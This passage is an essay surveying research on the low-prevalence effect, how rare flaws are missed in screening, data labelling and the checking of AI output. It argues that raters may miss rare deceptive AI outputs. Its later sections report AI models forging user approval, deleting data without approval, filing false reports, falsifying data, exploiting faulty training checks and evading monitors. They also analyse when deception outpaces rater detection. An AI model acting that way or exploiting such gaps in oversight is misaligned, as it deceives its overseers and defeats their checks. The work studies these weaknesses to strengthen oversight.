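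Some differences between people seem specific to rare targets. Goodhew and Edwards reported in 2024 that low prevalence harmed search performance less in older people. In a separate study, they linked egocentric personality traits to worse performance at low prevalence, because people with those traits quit early. Neither finding would justify hiring people by age or personality, but they suggest that a test for screeners should include rare targets, because a test in which half of the bags contain a weapon would not show who stops searching too soon when weapons are rare.

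Selecting better staff raises average performance but does not necessarily reduce the effect of prevalence. Even the best available staff might miss 10% of targets when targets are common and 25% when they are rare.

### Software that sorts cases

Software can raise prevalence without planting targets by selecting the cases most likely to contain one. Suppose 50 of 10,000 mammograms show a cancer, a prevalence of 0.5%. The software selects 1,000 mammograms, 45 of which show a cancer, so prevalence among them is 4.5%, nine times as high. If this reduces radiologists' miss rate from 30% to 20%, they will miss nine of the 45 cancers.

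The other five cancers are among the 9,000 mammograms that the software did not select. If nobody reads those, the total number of misses is 14, barely below the 15 that radiologists would have missed without any sorting. In general, if the software selects a share s of the cancers and radiologists find a share h of those, the overall miss rate is

1 − sh

If h is 80%, the software must select at least 87.5% of the cancers to match the original miss rate. Having people read the remaining pile would reduce misses, but cancers there are so rare, at about one in 1,800, that radiologists may be even more likely to miss them.

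In MASAI, a Swedish trial, software rated the risk of each mammogram, and the rating determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Lång and colleagues reported in 2023 that radiologists using this system did 44% less reading and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under ordinary double reading. This is strong evidence that sorting can work in a real clinic. The trial does not show how much of the benefit came from higher prevalence, because the software also gave radiologists its risk scores and marked suspicious areas on the images it rated riskier.

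### When the software misses a target

Other aids leave every case with the searcher but mark the ones that look suspicious. The searcher should then expect targets to be rarer among the unmarked cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bags contain a weapon, and the aid marks 90 of these along with 990 harmless bags. About 8% of the marked bags contain a weapon. Only ten of the 8,920 unmarked bags do, a prevalence of 0.11%.

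The ideal observer with a d′ of 2 would respond by requiring stronger evidence before reporting a weapon in an unmarked bag. If a miss weighs 99 times as much as a false alarm, this observer misses 16% of the weapons without the aid. With the aid, the observer misses about 54% of the weapons in unmarked bags, assuming that the aid's errors are unrelated to how hard a weapon is for a person to see. So sensible use of an aid that is usually right can make a searcher worse at catching the aid's mistakes.

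The observer in this example would still do better overall with the aid if they used its marks well, because 90% of the weapons are in bags that it marks. The danger is greatest when an attacker can find out what the aid fails to mark, because most of the weapons could then be in unmarked bags, where the observer least expects them.

Explaining to users how the aid works may not solve the problem. Kunar, Montana and Watson reported in 2024 that making computer-aided detection more transparent impaired people's decisions in visual search. Planting cases that the aid is known to miss would address searchers' expectations more directly. In the example above, planting about 80 such cases would raise the prevalence among unmarked bags back to 1%, which is still low enough to cause many misses.

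## Rare flaws in labelled data, messages and AI output

People label data to train AI systems, and they check the answers those systems give. A few studies of labels and messages have varied how often the important cases appear, but most studies of AI output have not.

### Majority votes on rare blood cells

Companies that need labelled images often collect several labels for each image from people without specialist training and use the majority label. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested how well this works when one of the labels is rare.

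The initial data came from experiments by Trueblood and other researchers, in which students judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blast cells. The students knew the prevalence of blast cells but got feedback only in practice. For 39 students, prevalence was 25%, 50% or 75%. Another 57 began at 50% and then moved to either 10% or 90%.

The students missed a larger share of the blast cells when the cells were rarer. At 10% prevalence, individuals missed 51.1%. Epping and colleagues then drew seven students' answers to each picture at random and took the majority answer. In most conditions, the majority answers had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than individuals' answers. But at 10% prevalence, voting increased the miss rate, which grew as the number of voters rose from one to seven.

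The arithmetic of voting explains why. Suppose each of seven people misses a target with probability m, independently of the others. The majority misses the target if at least four of them do, which has a probability of

35m⁴(1 − m)³ + 21m⁵(1 − m)² + 7m⁶(1 − m) + m⁷

| Miss rate of one person | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
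| 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% |

Voting makes the more likely answer even more likely, so it helps when the average person finds most targets and hurts when they miss most of them.

It is optimistic to assume that people's misses are independent, because some targets are harder for everyone. Suppose people miss 5% of the targets in one half of the pictures and 55% in the other half, for an overall miss rate of 30%. A majority vote of seven people will find nearly all the easy targets but miss 61% of the hard ones, so the overall miss rate will still be about 30% despite the six extra labels. When targets become rare and everyone's criterion for reporting one becomes stricter, more targets fall into the group that most people miss.

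One way round this is to require fewer votes. If two flags out of seven are enough, people who each independently miss 51.1% of targets will together miss 7%. If each person also flags 5% of clear cases by mistake, the group's false alarm rate will be about 4%, compared with 0.02% under majority rule.

### Planted pictures in a labelling contest

Epping and colleagues next ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged the same kind of blood cells. Two-thirds of the pictures were ones the platform would ordinarily need labelled, and 20% of these showed blast cells. The rest were planted pictures with known answers. Participants received feedback only on these, and only these counted towards the prizes.

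Blast cells appeared in 20% of the planted pictures for about half the participants and in 50% for the others. At 20%, individuals missed 35–40% of the blast cells among the other pictures and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the normal cells. At 50%, individuals missed fewer blast cells and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer together.

This result agrees with the experiments on planted targets in visual search and shows that an employer can change people's criterion without changing the real cases. But the experiment changed several things at once. Making blast cells more common among the planted pictures also raised the overall share of blast cells from 20% to 30%. And since only planted pictures earned points, participants who wanted to win had good reason to set a criterion that suited those pictures.

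### Correcting the labels afterwards

Some participants answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that a cell was a blast. Probabilities contain more information than yes/no answers. Nine people who each say 40% and nine who each say 2% would all vote "no", but their averages are very different.

When 20% of the planted pictures showed blast cells, the majority vote of nine yes/no answers missed 28% of the blast cells. If the participants' errors had been independent, the miss rate would have been between 17% and 27%, so their errors probably overlapped somewhat. Averaging nine probabilities missed considerably fewer blast cells.

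Epping and colleagues also tried to correct the probabilities, using the planted pictures to learn how far people's answers were off. For a stated probability p, the corrected probability f satisfies

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here α makes the answers more or less extreme, and β shifts them all up or down. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, an answer of 35% becomes 59%, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

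Correcting each person's answers separately raised individuals' miss rate to about 58% and lowered their false alarm rate to about 3%. This resembles the behaviour of an ideal observer who counts all errors equally and therefore needs stronger evidence to report a target when targets are rare. The corrections were probably also unreliable, because someone who labelled the minimum of 200 pictures saw only about 13 planted blast cells.

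Averaging these cautious answers did not help much. Among the pictures to which a group of nine gave an average probability of 29–43%, about three-quarters were blast cells. Each person had been cautious because their own evidence was limited, but nine people who all have some suspicion provide stronger evidence than one. When the researchers applied the same correction to the group averages, the miss rate fell to about 9% and the false alarm rate stayed at about 3%.

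The researchers then trained image-recognition models on each set of labels. The models' errors largely followed the pattern of errors in the labels. Models trained on the yes/no labels missed 24% of blast cells, slightly less than the 28% missed in the labels. Models trained on the twice-corrected labels missed the fewest.

This is the closest evidence about people who produce data for AI systems, and it shows that rarity can affect both the labels and the models. However, blast cells made up at least 10% of the pictures in every condition. People can also judge a cell at a glance, whereas an AI's answer may take minutes to read and check.

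### Rare attacks in an inbox

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the low-prevalence effect in office work. Participants handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, of which 1%, 5% or 20% carried a cyberattack. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. As attacks became rarer, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of their frequency, the same relation that Mitroff and Biggs found in their smartphone game.

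The experiment varied prevalence directly, but it was small. According to the security company Kaspersky, the participants were 33 students and the attacks were malware in email attachments. At the 1% attack rate, each person received three attacks. The experiment also tested only three rates, which is too few to establish the shape of a curve. Because the threat was in the attachment, people may have caught it without judging whether the text was true.

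Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which filters that block more attacks make people worse at catching the rest. They add that someone could create these conditions to weaken an opponent's staff.

Other phishing experiments often cannot test this because half of their emails are fake. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* used such a mix and acknowledges that real inboxes contain far fewer phishing emails. Its participants also knew the research topic, which probably made them more suspicious than people at work.

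### Judging who is lying

Psychologists who study lie detection have long known that people's accuracy depends on how many of the messages are lies. Most people are inclined to believe what they hear, so they judge true messages correctly more often than lies. In 2001, Park and Levine put this into a formula, which Levine summarises on a personal website:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

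Someone who correctly judges 80% of truths and 40% of lies has an overall accuracy of 60% when half the messages are lies and 76% when one in ten is. They miss 60% of the lies in both cases. The formula therefore describes how the mix of messages changes overall accuracy but does not predict a low-prevalence effect. For this reason, *Deceptively simple* warns against measuring skill by overall accuracy when lies and truths are unequal in number.

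In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Judges' accuracy rose linearly with the share of true messages (average r = 0.61), whether they took part in the conversation or only watched.

The formula predicts a straight line if people's readiness to call something a lie stays the same. If they became readier to believe messages when lies were rare, accuracy would rise along a curve. In the example above, when 10% of messages were lies, someone who judged 90% of truths and 25% of lies correctly would be right 83.5% of the time instead of 76%. The straight line is therefore some evidence against a large low-prevalence effect in lie detection. But a slight curve is hard to distinguish from a line, and the share of lies that people miss would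 be a much clearer measure than overall accuracy.

Most research on lie detection cannot show whether people miss more lies when lies are rare, because the experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which reanalyses a large collection of earlier experiments, describes this even split as ubiquitous in the field.

*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* proposes that people's readiness to believe is a sensible adaptation to settings where most information is accurate. If so, people who read mostly true statements should become more likely to believe false ones, and the low-prevalence effect would extend to reading.

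### People checking AI drafts, ratings and code

In 2025, Biro and other researchers published a test of how well doctors check AI-written replies to patients. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. The researchers counted an error as caught if the doctor removed it before "sending" the reply.

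According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a miss rate of about 65–75%. The doctors sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited. They must therefore have edited many others and left the error in. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

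Every doctor saw the same mix of drafts, 22% of which contained errors, so the study could not measure whether rarity mattered. But it shows that people can miss most errors even when errors are fairly common.

Experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos did somewhat better. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in about a quarter of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1. They also rarely acted on their doubts, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The share of planted errors did not vary, so this study doesn't measure the effect of rarity either.

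*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people doing programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any obvious failure. People often missed the hidden defects and felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. More frequent defects might have prompted them to check more, but would not have taught them which checks to run or how to interpret the results.

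### Grades from an AI or a fellow teacher

People may also check less carefully because of who they think did the work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked teachers to review a piece of student work with an incorrect score, either too harsh or too lenient. Some teachers read that an AI had given the score, and others read that a person had.

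The experiment included 1,339 teachers in Greece. In the version where the score was too harsh, according to Silicon Canals, the work deserved eight points but had received five, and the teachers had all the information they needed to work this out. The gap between their revised score and the correct one was 22% larger if they believed the original score came from an AI. When the original score was too lenient, this belief made no detectable difference.

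Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that teachers were least likely to challenge a harsh AI score if they were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology.

The experiment tests the effect of the label, because the score was wrong for every teacher. Goulas and colleagues found that teachers attributed more ability and responsibility to the AI when it was harsh, and that this explained over half of the difference. Teachers seem to have taken strictness as a sign of competence. They did not correct lenient AI scores less, as they should have if the AI label had made them think an error was unlikely, the way low prevalence does.

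### Why accurate AI makes checking expensive

Checking takes effort, and the more accurate an AI is, the less often that effort changes anything. Bastani and Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call the result the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they conclude that an organisation may sensibly delay using a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

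Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version of the argument. An AI makes an error with probability p, and a worker who puts in effort e corrects the error with probability q(e). The final answer is then correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

A worker who makes no effort is right with probability 1 − p. Checking therefore raises the chance of a correct answer by only p × q(e), which becomes tiny as the AI improves.

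Suppose a worker values the effort of checking an answer at $1, checking catches 80% of errors, and the employer pays a fixed amount for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of payment by eight percentage points, so the payment must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile. The minimum rises to $125 if the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and to $1,250 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Nearly all of the money goes to answers that the AI would have got right anyway.

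Yin and colleagues prove that even cleverer payment schemes cannot fully solve this problem if they depend only on whether the final answers are correct. For workers who value each extra dollar equally, the minimum payment must still grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower but still without limit. Paying for performance on ordinary questions with known answers doesn't help either, since the AI gets nearly all of those right too.

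Their solution is to plant errors in the AI's output and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. In the example, if the employer plants errors in 5% of answers, a bonus of $25 makes checking worthwhile, because a worker who checks will earn it on 4% of answers. The expected cost is $1 per answer, the same as the cost of the worker's effort, no matter how accurate the AI is. The employer can make up the errors or reuse real ones that people have corrected. The scheme fails if workers can tell the planted errors from real ones.

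These mathematical results assume workers who know the error rate and care only about money and effort. They explain why such a worker might stop checking, but they don't show how many errors real raters miss. Some people will check carefully out of pride or concern for others, and some will overlook errors even when they are well paid to check.

### Rational checking can produce a low-prevalence effect

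The same problem arises for people who do care about the errors that get through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a checker who wants to minimise the total time that a piece of work costs, including the time someone later spends dealing with a missed error. In the model, the chance that an error remains unfound after V minutes of checking is

e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. The first minutes of checking are therefore the most useful, and at some point another minute costs more than it can be expected to save.

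In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if nobody catches it. The best policy is to check until the chance that the draft still contains an error falls to about 0.85%. If the chance is already lower than that when the AI delivers the draft, the checker should not check it.

Lijo concludes that a better AI makes the work faster but does not make the final product more accurate until the AI is good enough to need no checking. In the same equations, the miss rate rises steeply as errors become rare.

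| Share of drafts with an error | Best time to spend checking | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 3% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% |

This checker shows a low-prevalence effect without any lapse of attention or failure to recognise an error. The effect occurs because the checker stops searching sooner when errors are rare, which is the right choice under the calculation's assumptions. One of those assumptions is that rare errors are as harmful as common ones. If the rare errors are the most harmful, the checker should search for longer.

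### An AI reviewer that knows the error rate

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs drafted by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief contained nine figures about three companies, and at most one figure was wrong. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time. Lijo told the reviewer to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost. Looking up all nine lines therefore saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of the drafts contained an error.

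When the reviewer learned the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase in effort. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of the reviews. At 5% it checked every line in 54% of them, and from 10% upwards it always did. It seems to have calculated whether a full check was worthwhile and done one only when it was.

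In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but the instructions put the rate at 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and missed the error in 9 of the 12 drafts that had one, a miss rate of 75%. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it missed none. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified helped little. The reviewer often noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

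All these misses came from lines the reviewer never looked up. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. In the terms used to explain human misses, the false error rate changed the reviewer's quitting threshold, not its ability to recognise an error.

The result shows that believing errors are rare can by itself make an AI reviewer miss most of them. It doesn't show whether an AI reviewer becomes less careful after seeing many correct drafts, because each review was a separate session. It also doesn't show how many errors the reviewer misses when errors really are rare, since there were no flawed drafts at the 2% rate and only one at 5%. Lijo notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

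AI checkers also miss some errors for reasons unrelated to rarity. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on medical notes that each had a single flaw. The judges were fairly good at marking down notes with an added or altered fact, but close to chance on notes with a fact removed. Doctors in Biro's research caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people and AI reviewers may miss different things.

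### The experiment nobody has done

No published experiment appears to have varied how often generative AI outputs are flawed and measured what share of the flawed outputs people miss. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on how people handle AI errors. Some tested whether people cope better when the AI explains its answers, expresses uncertainty or changes its tone, and others tested whether training or a description of the AI's typical failures helps.

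The closest test with human participants measured trust. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded.

People who had seen one failure bid $0.27 on average, compared with $0.24 after three failures and $0.21 after five. They trusted the tool more when errors were rarer, but the difference was small. Someone who expected the same success rate as in the demonstration, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants may have doubted their ability to write good instructions for the tool. That would explain why bids were low overall, but it less easily explains why they differed so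 little. The experiment cannot show whether trust led people to miss errors, because the researchers let them see which diagrams were wrong.

An experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, comes closer to measuring the effect on people's work. Recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none, according to an account by Ethan Mollick quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. Harvard D3 describes Dell'Acqua's explanation as "falling asleep at the wheel", meaning that people stop gathering information and judging for themselves when the AI seems reliable. This is good reason to expect people to check less when errors are rare. But the quality of the recruiters' decisions doesn't show what share of the AI's errors they missed, and a reader can't inspect predictions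 about applicants for false claims as they could a text.

The time raters would need may be one reason why the direct experiment is missing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 55%, researchers would need about 170 flawed outputs at each prevalence, and more if certain raters or outputs accounted for many of the misses. Raters would have to check 17,000 outputs to encounter that many flaws at 1% prevalence, which would take about 570 hours at two minutes each, compared with about 57 hours at 10% prevalence.

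## The argument that raters will miss rare deceptive AI outputs

Raters are the people who score, label or approve AI outputs. A deceptive output leads the reader to a false belief and is built or selected to pass as correct. Without a direct experiment, the case for expecting raters to show a low-prevalence effect with deceptive outputs is an argument by analogy with airport screening and radiology:

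1. Deceptive outputs are a small share of what raters see.
2. Judging an answer resembles searching a bag or a mammogram in the ways that lead people to miss rare targets.
3. Raters seldom learn what they have missed, so they cannot correct themselves.
4. Pay and time pressure do not make up for the rarity of deceptive outputs.
5. Adding more raters does not solve the problem, because they tend to miss the same outputs.

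The first three premises are reasons to expect the effect, and the last two are reasons to doubt that the usual remedies would remove it.

### How rare deceptive outputs are

AI companies publish reports called system cards on the safety tests of their models. Two from September 2026 give relevant rates: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both companies counted behaviour related to deception, but neither measured the share of outputs that were deceptive.

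| What the company counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: internal use in which Fable 5.1 worked around a restriction, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised | Less than 0.01% of completions |
| OpenAI: simulated coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra did something a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval | 0.063% |
| Anthropic: training episodes in which Mythos 5.1's final report contradicted what it had done | 0.18% |
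| OpenAI: simulated coding tasks with a milder problem, such as an overstated claim of success | 13.62% |

The first three rates are lower than the prevalence of cancer in breast screening. At a rate of 0.18%, a rater who read 200 outputs a day would come across a false final report about once every three days. Something that happened in 0.01% of outputs would turn up once every ten working weeks.

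However, the rates depend heavily on the model and the task. Apollo Research, an outside tester, gave two OpenAI models the same simulated research task. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Raters checking Sol's work on that task would not have been looking for a rare target. Milder problems also occur in about one in seven ordinary coding tasks.

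Seeing mild problems often may do little to keep raters alert to serious ones, just as adding water bottles to bags did not help people find guns. The first premise is therefore plausible for serious deception in routine work, but not for every task.

The published rates also include only what the companies' classifiers detected. Anthropic built its classifier for false reports to flag only clear-cut cases, and if it finds one in five false reports, the true rate is 0.9% instead of 0.18%. False flags make the published rates too high. OpenAI's 0.063% represents 34 of 54,218 tasks, and a monitor that wrongly flagged one task in 2,000 would produce about 27 flags. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours may be too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of tests.

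### Whether judging an answer is like searching

In one case that Anthropic describes, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval to delete something. It quoted the user giving approval, but the user had never written those words. Nothing about the quotation itself looks wrong. To catch the deception, a rater would have to check the conversation and find that the message was not there.

If an output cites a message that isn't in the conversation, a rater could miss the error by stopping the search too early or by having too strict a criterion for flagging an output. A rater who expects no deception may not look back through the conversation. One who does look and can't find the message may assume that they overlooked it and approve the output anyway.

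Early stopping alone could greatly increase the miss rate. Suppose a rater checks six of the ten claims in each answer and recognises 90% of the false claims they check. If each answer has at most one false claim, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, the rater misses 46% of false claims. If a long run of correct answers leads the rater to check only three claims per answer, the miss rate rises to 73%.

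Failing to look at the target is probably less of a problem when a rater reads a short answer than when they scan thousands of lines of an AI agent's log.

The main objection is that the low-prevalence effect may not extend to judgments of meaning. When unethical research proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, and lie-detection experiments found no clear sign that people became more trusting when lies were rare. But the students judged proposals with no definite right answer, and the people judging lies usually had no source to check. Checking an AI's claim against a source is more like searching for a target. The experiment with rare email attacks supports this comparison, but it was small. The second premise therefore has a plausible mechanism but little direct evidence.

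### Raters who never learn what they missed

A rater who approves a false claim usually moves on to the next answer without learning of the mistake. In the laboratory, the low-prevalence effect is generally weaker without feedback. Cox suggests that people who get no feedback may suspect that they are missing targets and become more willing to report one. Raters might likewise widen their definition of deception and flag more outputs.

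A wider definition would not necessarily help raters catch deceptive outputs. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues, people changed their judgments of borderline cases, but a deceptive output that passes as correct does not look borderline. Raters might object to more answers that are clumsy but honest and still approve the deceptive ones. Nobody appears to have tested this with deceptive text.

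People can also become stricter without feedback if they already know that targets are rare, as the students who judged blood cells did. Raters may know from their own use of AI that most answers are honest.

If a supervisor reviews only the outputs that raters flag, the raters will learn about their false alarms but not their misses, which would tend to make them flag fewer outputs.

The third premise is therefore incomplete. A lack of feedback stops raters who already expect honest answers from finding their mistakes, but it does not by itself make people miss rare targets.

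### Pay, time and misplaced confidence

Employers who try to offset the rarity of errors by paying a fixed amount for each correct answer give people little reason to check, as Yin and colleagues showed.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how well people check AI answers, and offered some participants $15 for each correct answer. They presented the work at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the participants saw which one an AI had chosen and why. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right 75% of the time.

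Participants estimated the probability of each answer before and after reading the AI's response, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every AI answer.

Participants were more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true of the last 39 participants, the only ones eligible for the bonus. They could spend more than 20 minutes on a question, but few did.

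Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what people already believe. Participants may have trusted the AI's conclusion more whenever they found support for any of its claims. The participants' research still helped somewhat, because their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

The experiment cannot show how much of this confidence came from believing that the AI was usually right, because it had no comparison group who believed that the AI was usually wrong. The questions were also hard, so people may have found misleading evidence. Ten others who did the research without seeing the AI's answers were right 73% of the time. This suggests that seeing an answer made little difference to average accuracy, but ten people are too few to be sure.

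The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of rarity, because a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong for every participant. It does show that people can remain confident in wrong answers even when they have a substantial bonus and time for research. The researchers did not assign the $15 bonus at random, so they could not measure how much it helped. In an earlier experiment, they told a random half of participants about a possible £6 bonus, which made no detectable difference. But that bonus depended on how well an AI performed when it imitated the participant's questions, which is very different from paying someone to catch errors.

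Yin and colleagues propose paying raters for each planted error they catch, which would give raters more reason to check. Whether the fourth premise is true therefore depends on how raters are paid.

### Adding more raters

Suppose two raters check each output and either of them can reject it. Each misses a share m of the deceptive outputs, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

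m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two raters each miss 30% of deceptive outputs, both miss 9% of them when their misses are independent. This rises to 19.5% when the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and to 30% when they always miss the same outputs.

Raters' misses could be correlated because they all expect deception to be rare, as Epping and colleagues argue about people who label rare events. Seeing the same persuasive answer could also make their misses correlated. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's answer without research suggestions had similar scores, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, compared with 12 among the ten people who did not see the AI's answers. If the participants who saw the answer had each had a 74% chance of being right on every question, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about six points. The narrower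 spread suggests that most of them did well where the AI was right and badly where it was wrong.

Selection can also lead raters to miss the same outputs. An output that survives because it convinced one rater will probably convince others with similar knowledge and instructions.

An employer can reduce the correlation by giving raters different jobs. One could check the sources, another run the code, and a third argue for the opposite conclusion. The output would be rejected if any rater objected, but this rule increases false alarms. Three raters who each independently object to 10% of honest outputs will together reject 27% of them. The fifth premise is therefore strong when similar raters vote by majority and weaker when they do different kinds of checking.

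### Outputs that adapt to the inspector

If raters approve a certain kind of deceptive output, training on their ratings can make it more common, even if nobody intended this, because training makes the kinds of outputs that score well more likely. A smuggler may also adapt to screeners by hiding a gun better next time, but usually learns little from each attempt. AI training can adapt much faster because it involves scoring many outputs.

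Anthropic found a similar problem with automated scoring. Some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks began at a login screen but did not supply a password, and the scoring rewarded attempts to guess one. Anthropic also found the model guessing passwords in tasks without this fault. A wider audit found that about half of the computer-use training tasks rewarded shortcuts or left room for them. Anthropic had tested the tasks beforehand, but partly with older, less capable models that could not find the shortcuts.

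This shows that training can reinforce behaviour that gets past a faulty check, though the check here was software, not a human rater.

Training can also make deception less common when the checks detect it. According to Anthropic, the share of training episodes with a false final report fell from about 0.45% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Claude Fable 5. The newer model probably made fewer false reports, but the measured share could also fall if false reports became harder for the classifier to recognise.

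### An illustrative break-even point

A simple example shows how making deception rare could weaken the checks that keep it rare. Suppose a deceptive output that passes earns g more reward in training than an honest one, and a deceptive output that raters catch loses L. If raters catch a share h of deceptive outputs, the average advantage of deception is

(1 − h)g − hL

Deception breaks even when this is zero, which happens at

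L = g(1 − h)/h

The Boston radiologists' catch rate was 88% at 50% prevalence and 70% at about 1% prevalence. The break-even penalty is 0.14g at a catch rate of 88% and 0.43g at 70%. No study has shown that raters' catch rates would change by the same amount.

Suppose a deceptive output gains reward g when raters miss it and loses 0.3g when they catch it. While deceptive outputs are common and raters catch 88% of them, each one loses 0.14g on average, so training makes them rarer. If the catch rate then falls to 70%, each one gains 0.09g on average, and training starts to make them more common again.

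If the catch rate changes gradually with prevalence, the two tendencies balance at

h = g/(g + L)

which is 77% in this example. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2, who gives a miss ten times the weight of a false alarm, has a catch rate of 77% when 5.6% of outputs are deceptive. Under these assumptions, deception would settle at about 5.6% instead of disappearing.

A larger penalty would help. If L equals g, deception pays only when raters catch less than half of it. But raters also flag honest outputs by mistake, and these outputs would receive the same penalty. If raters wrongly flag a share f of honest outputs, the break-even penalty becomes

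L = g(1 − h)/(h − f)

With a false alarm rate of 10%, the required penalty is 0.15g at a catch rate of 88% and 0.5g at 70%. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors with the same false alarm rate, which would require a penalty of about 1.65g. As the catch rate h approaches the false alarm rate f, the required penalty grows without limit, because raters who can't tell deceptive outputs from honest ones punish both equally often.

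In real training, developers use signals other than human ratings, and training can reinforce a deceptive strategy only if the model produces it. A model that learns to deceive in one task may also deceive in others where deception brings no reward.

### What raters can do that screeners cannot

Raters have some advantages over people who search images. They can often look up a source, run the code in an answer, compare two answers or ask another AI to criticise one. A rater who runs a program no longer has to judge whether it looks correct.

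People can resist a misleading output when they have other information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers who used a computed risk score to help decide which cases to pursue. Because of an error, the system sometimes displayed the wrong score. The workers' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the wrong ones on the screen. They pursued about 30% of the cases that the system displayed as lowest risk. However, these errors were accidental, and nobody had selected them to be convincing.

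Seeing arguments for both sides can also help. In the earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each used an AI to help answer four questions, one of which the AI tended to get wrong. The half who first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers were right more often on the questions the AI got wrong, although their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Some participants also caught the AI contradicting itself when they questioned it, but the researchers warn that this would probably not work against a competently deceptive model.

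An AI can also do some of the checking. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an AI monitor that reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions found every incident that staff had reported, and others they had not. It is still unknown how many incidents both the monitor and the staff missed. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, so a deceptive AI might adapt its outputs to an AI monitor as well as to human raters.

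These tools help only if raters use them. A rater who expects an honest answer may not bother, much like Lijo's AI reviewer when its instructions understated the error rate. An employer could avoid this by automating some checks, such as running every program before a rater sees it.

### Flaws that raters cannot recognise at any prevalence

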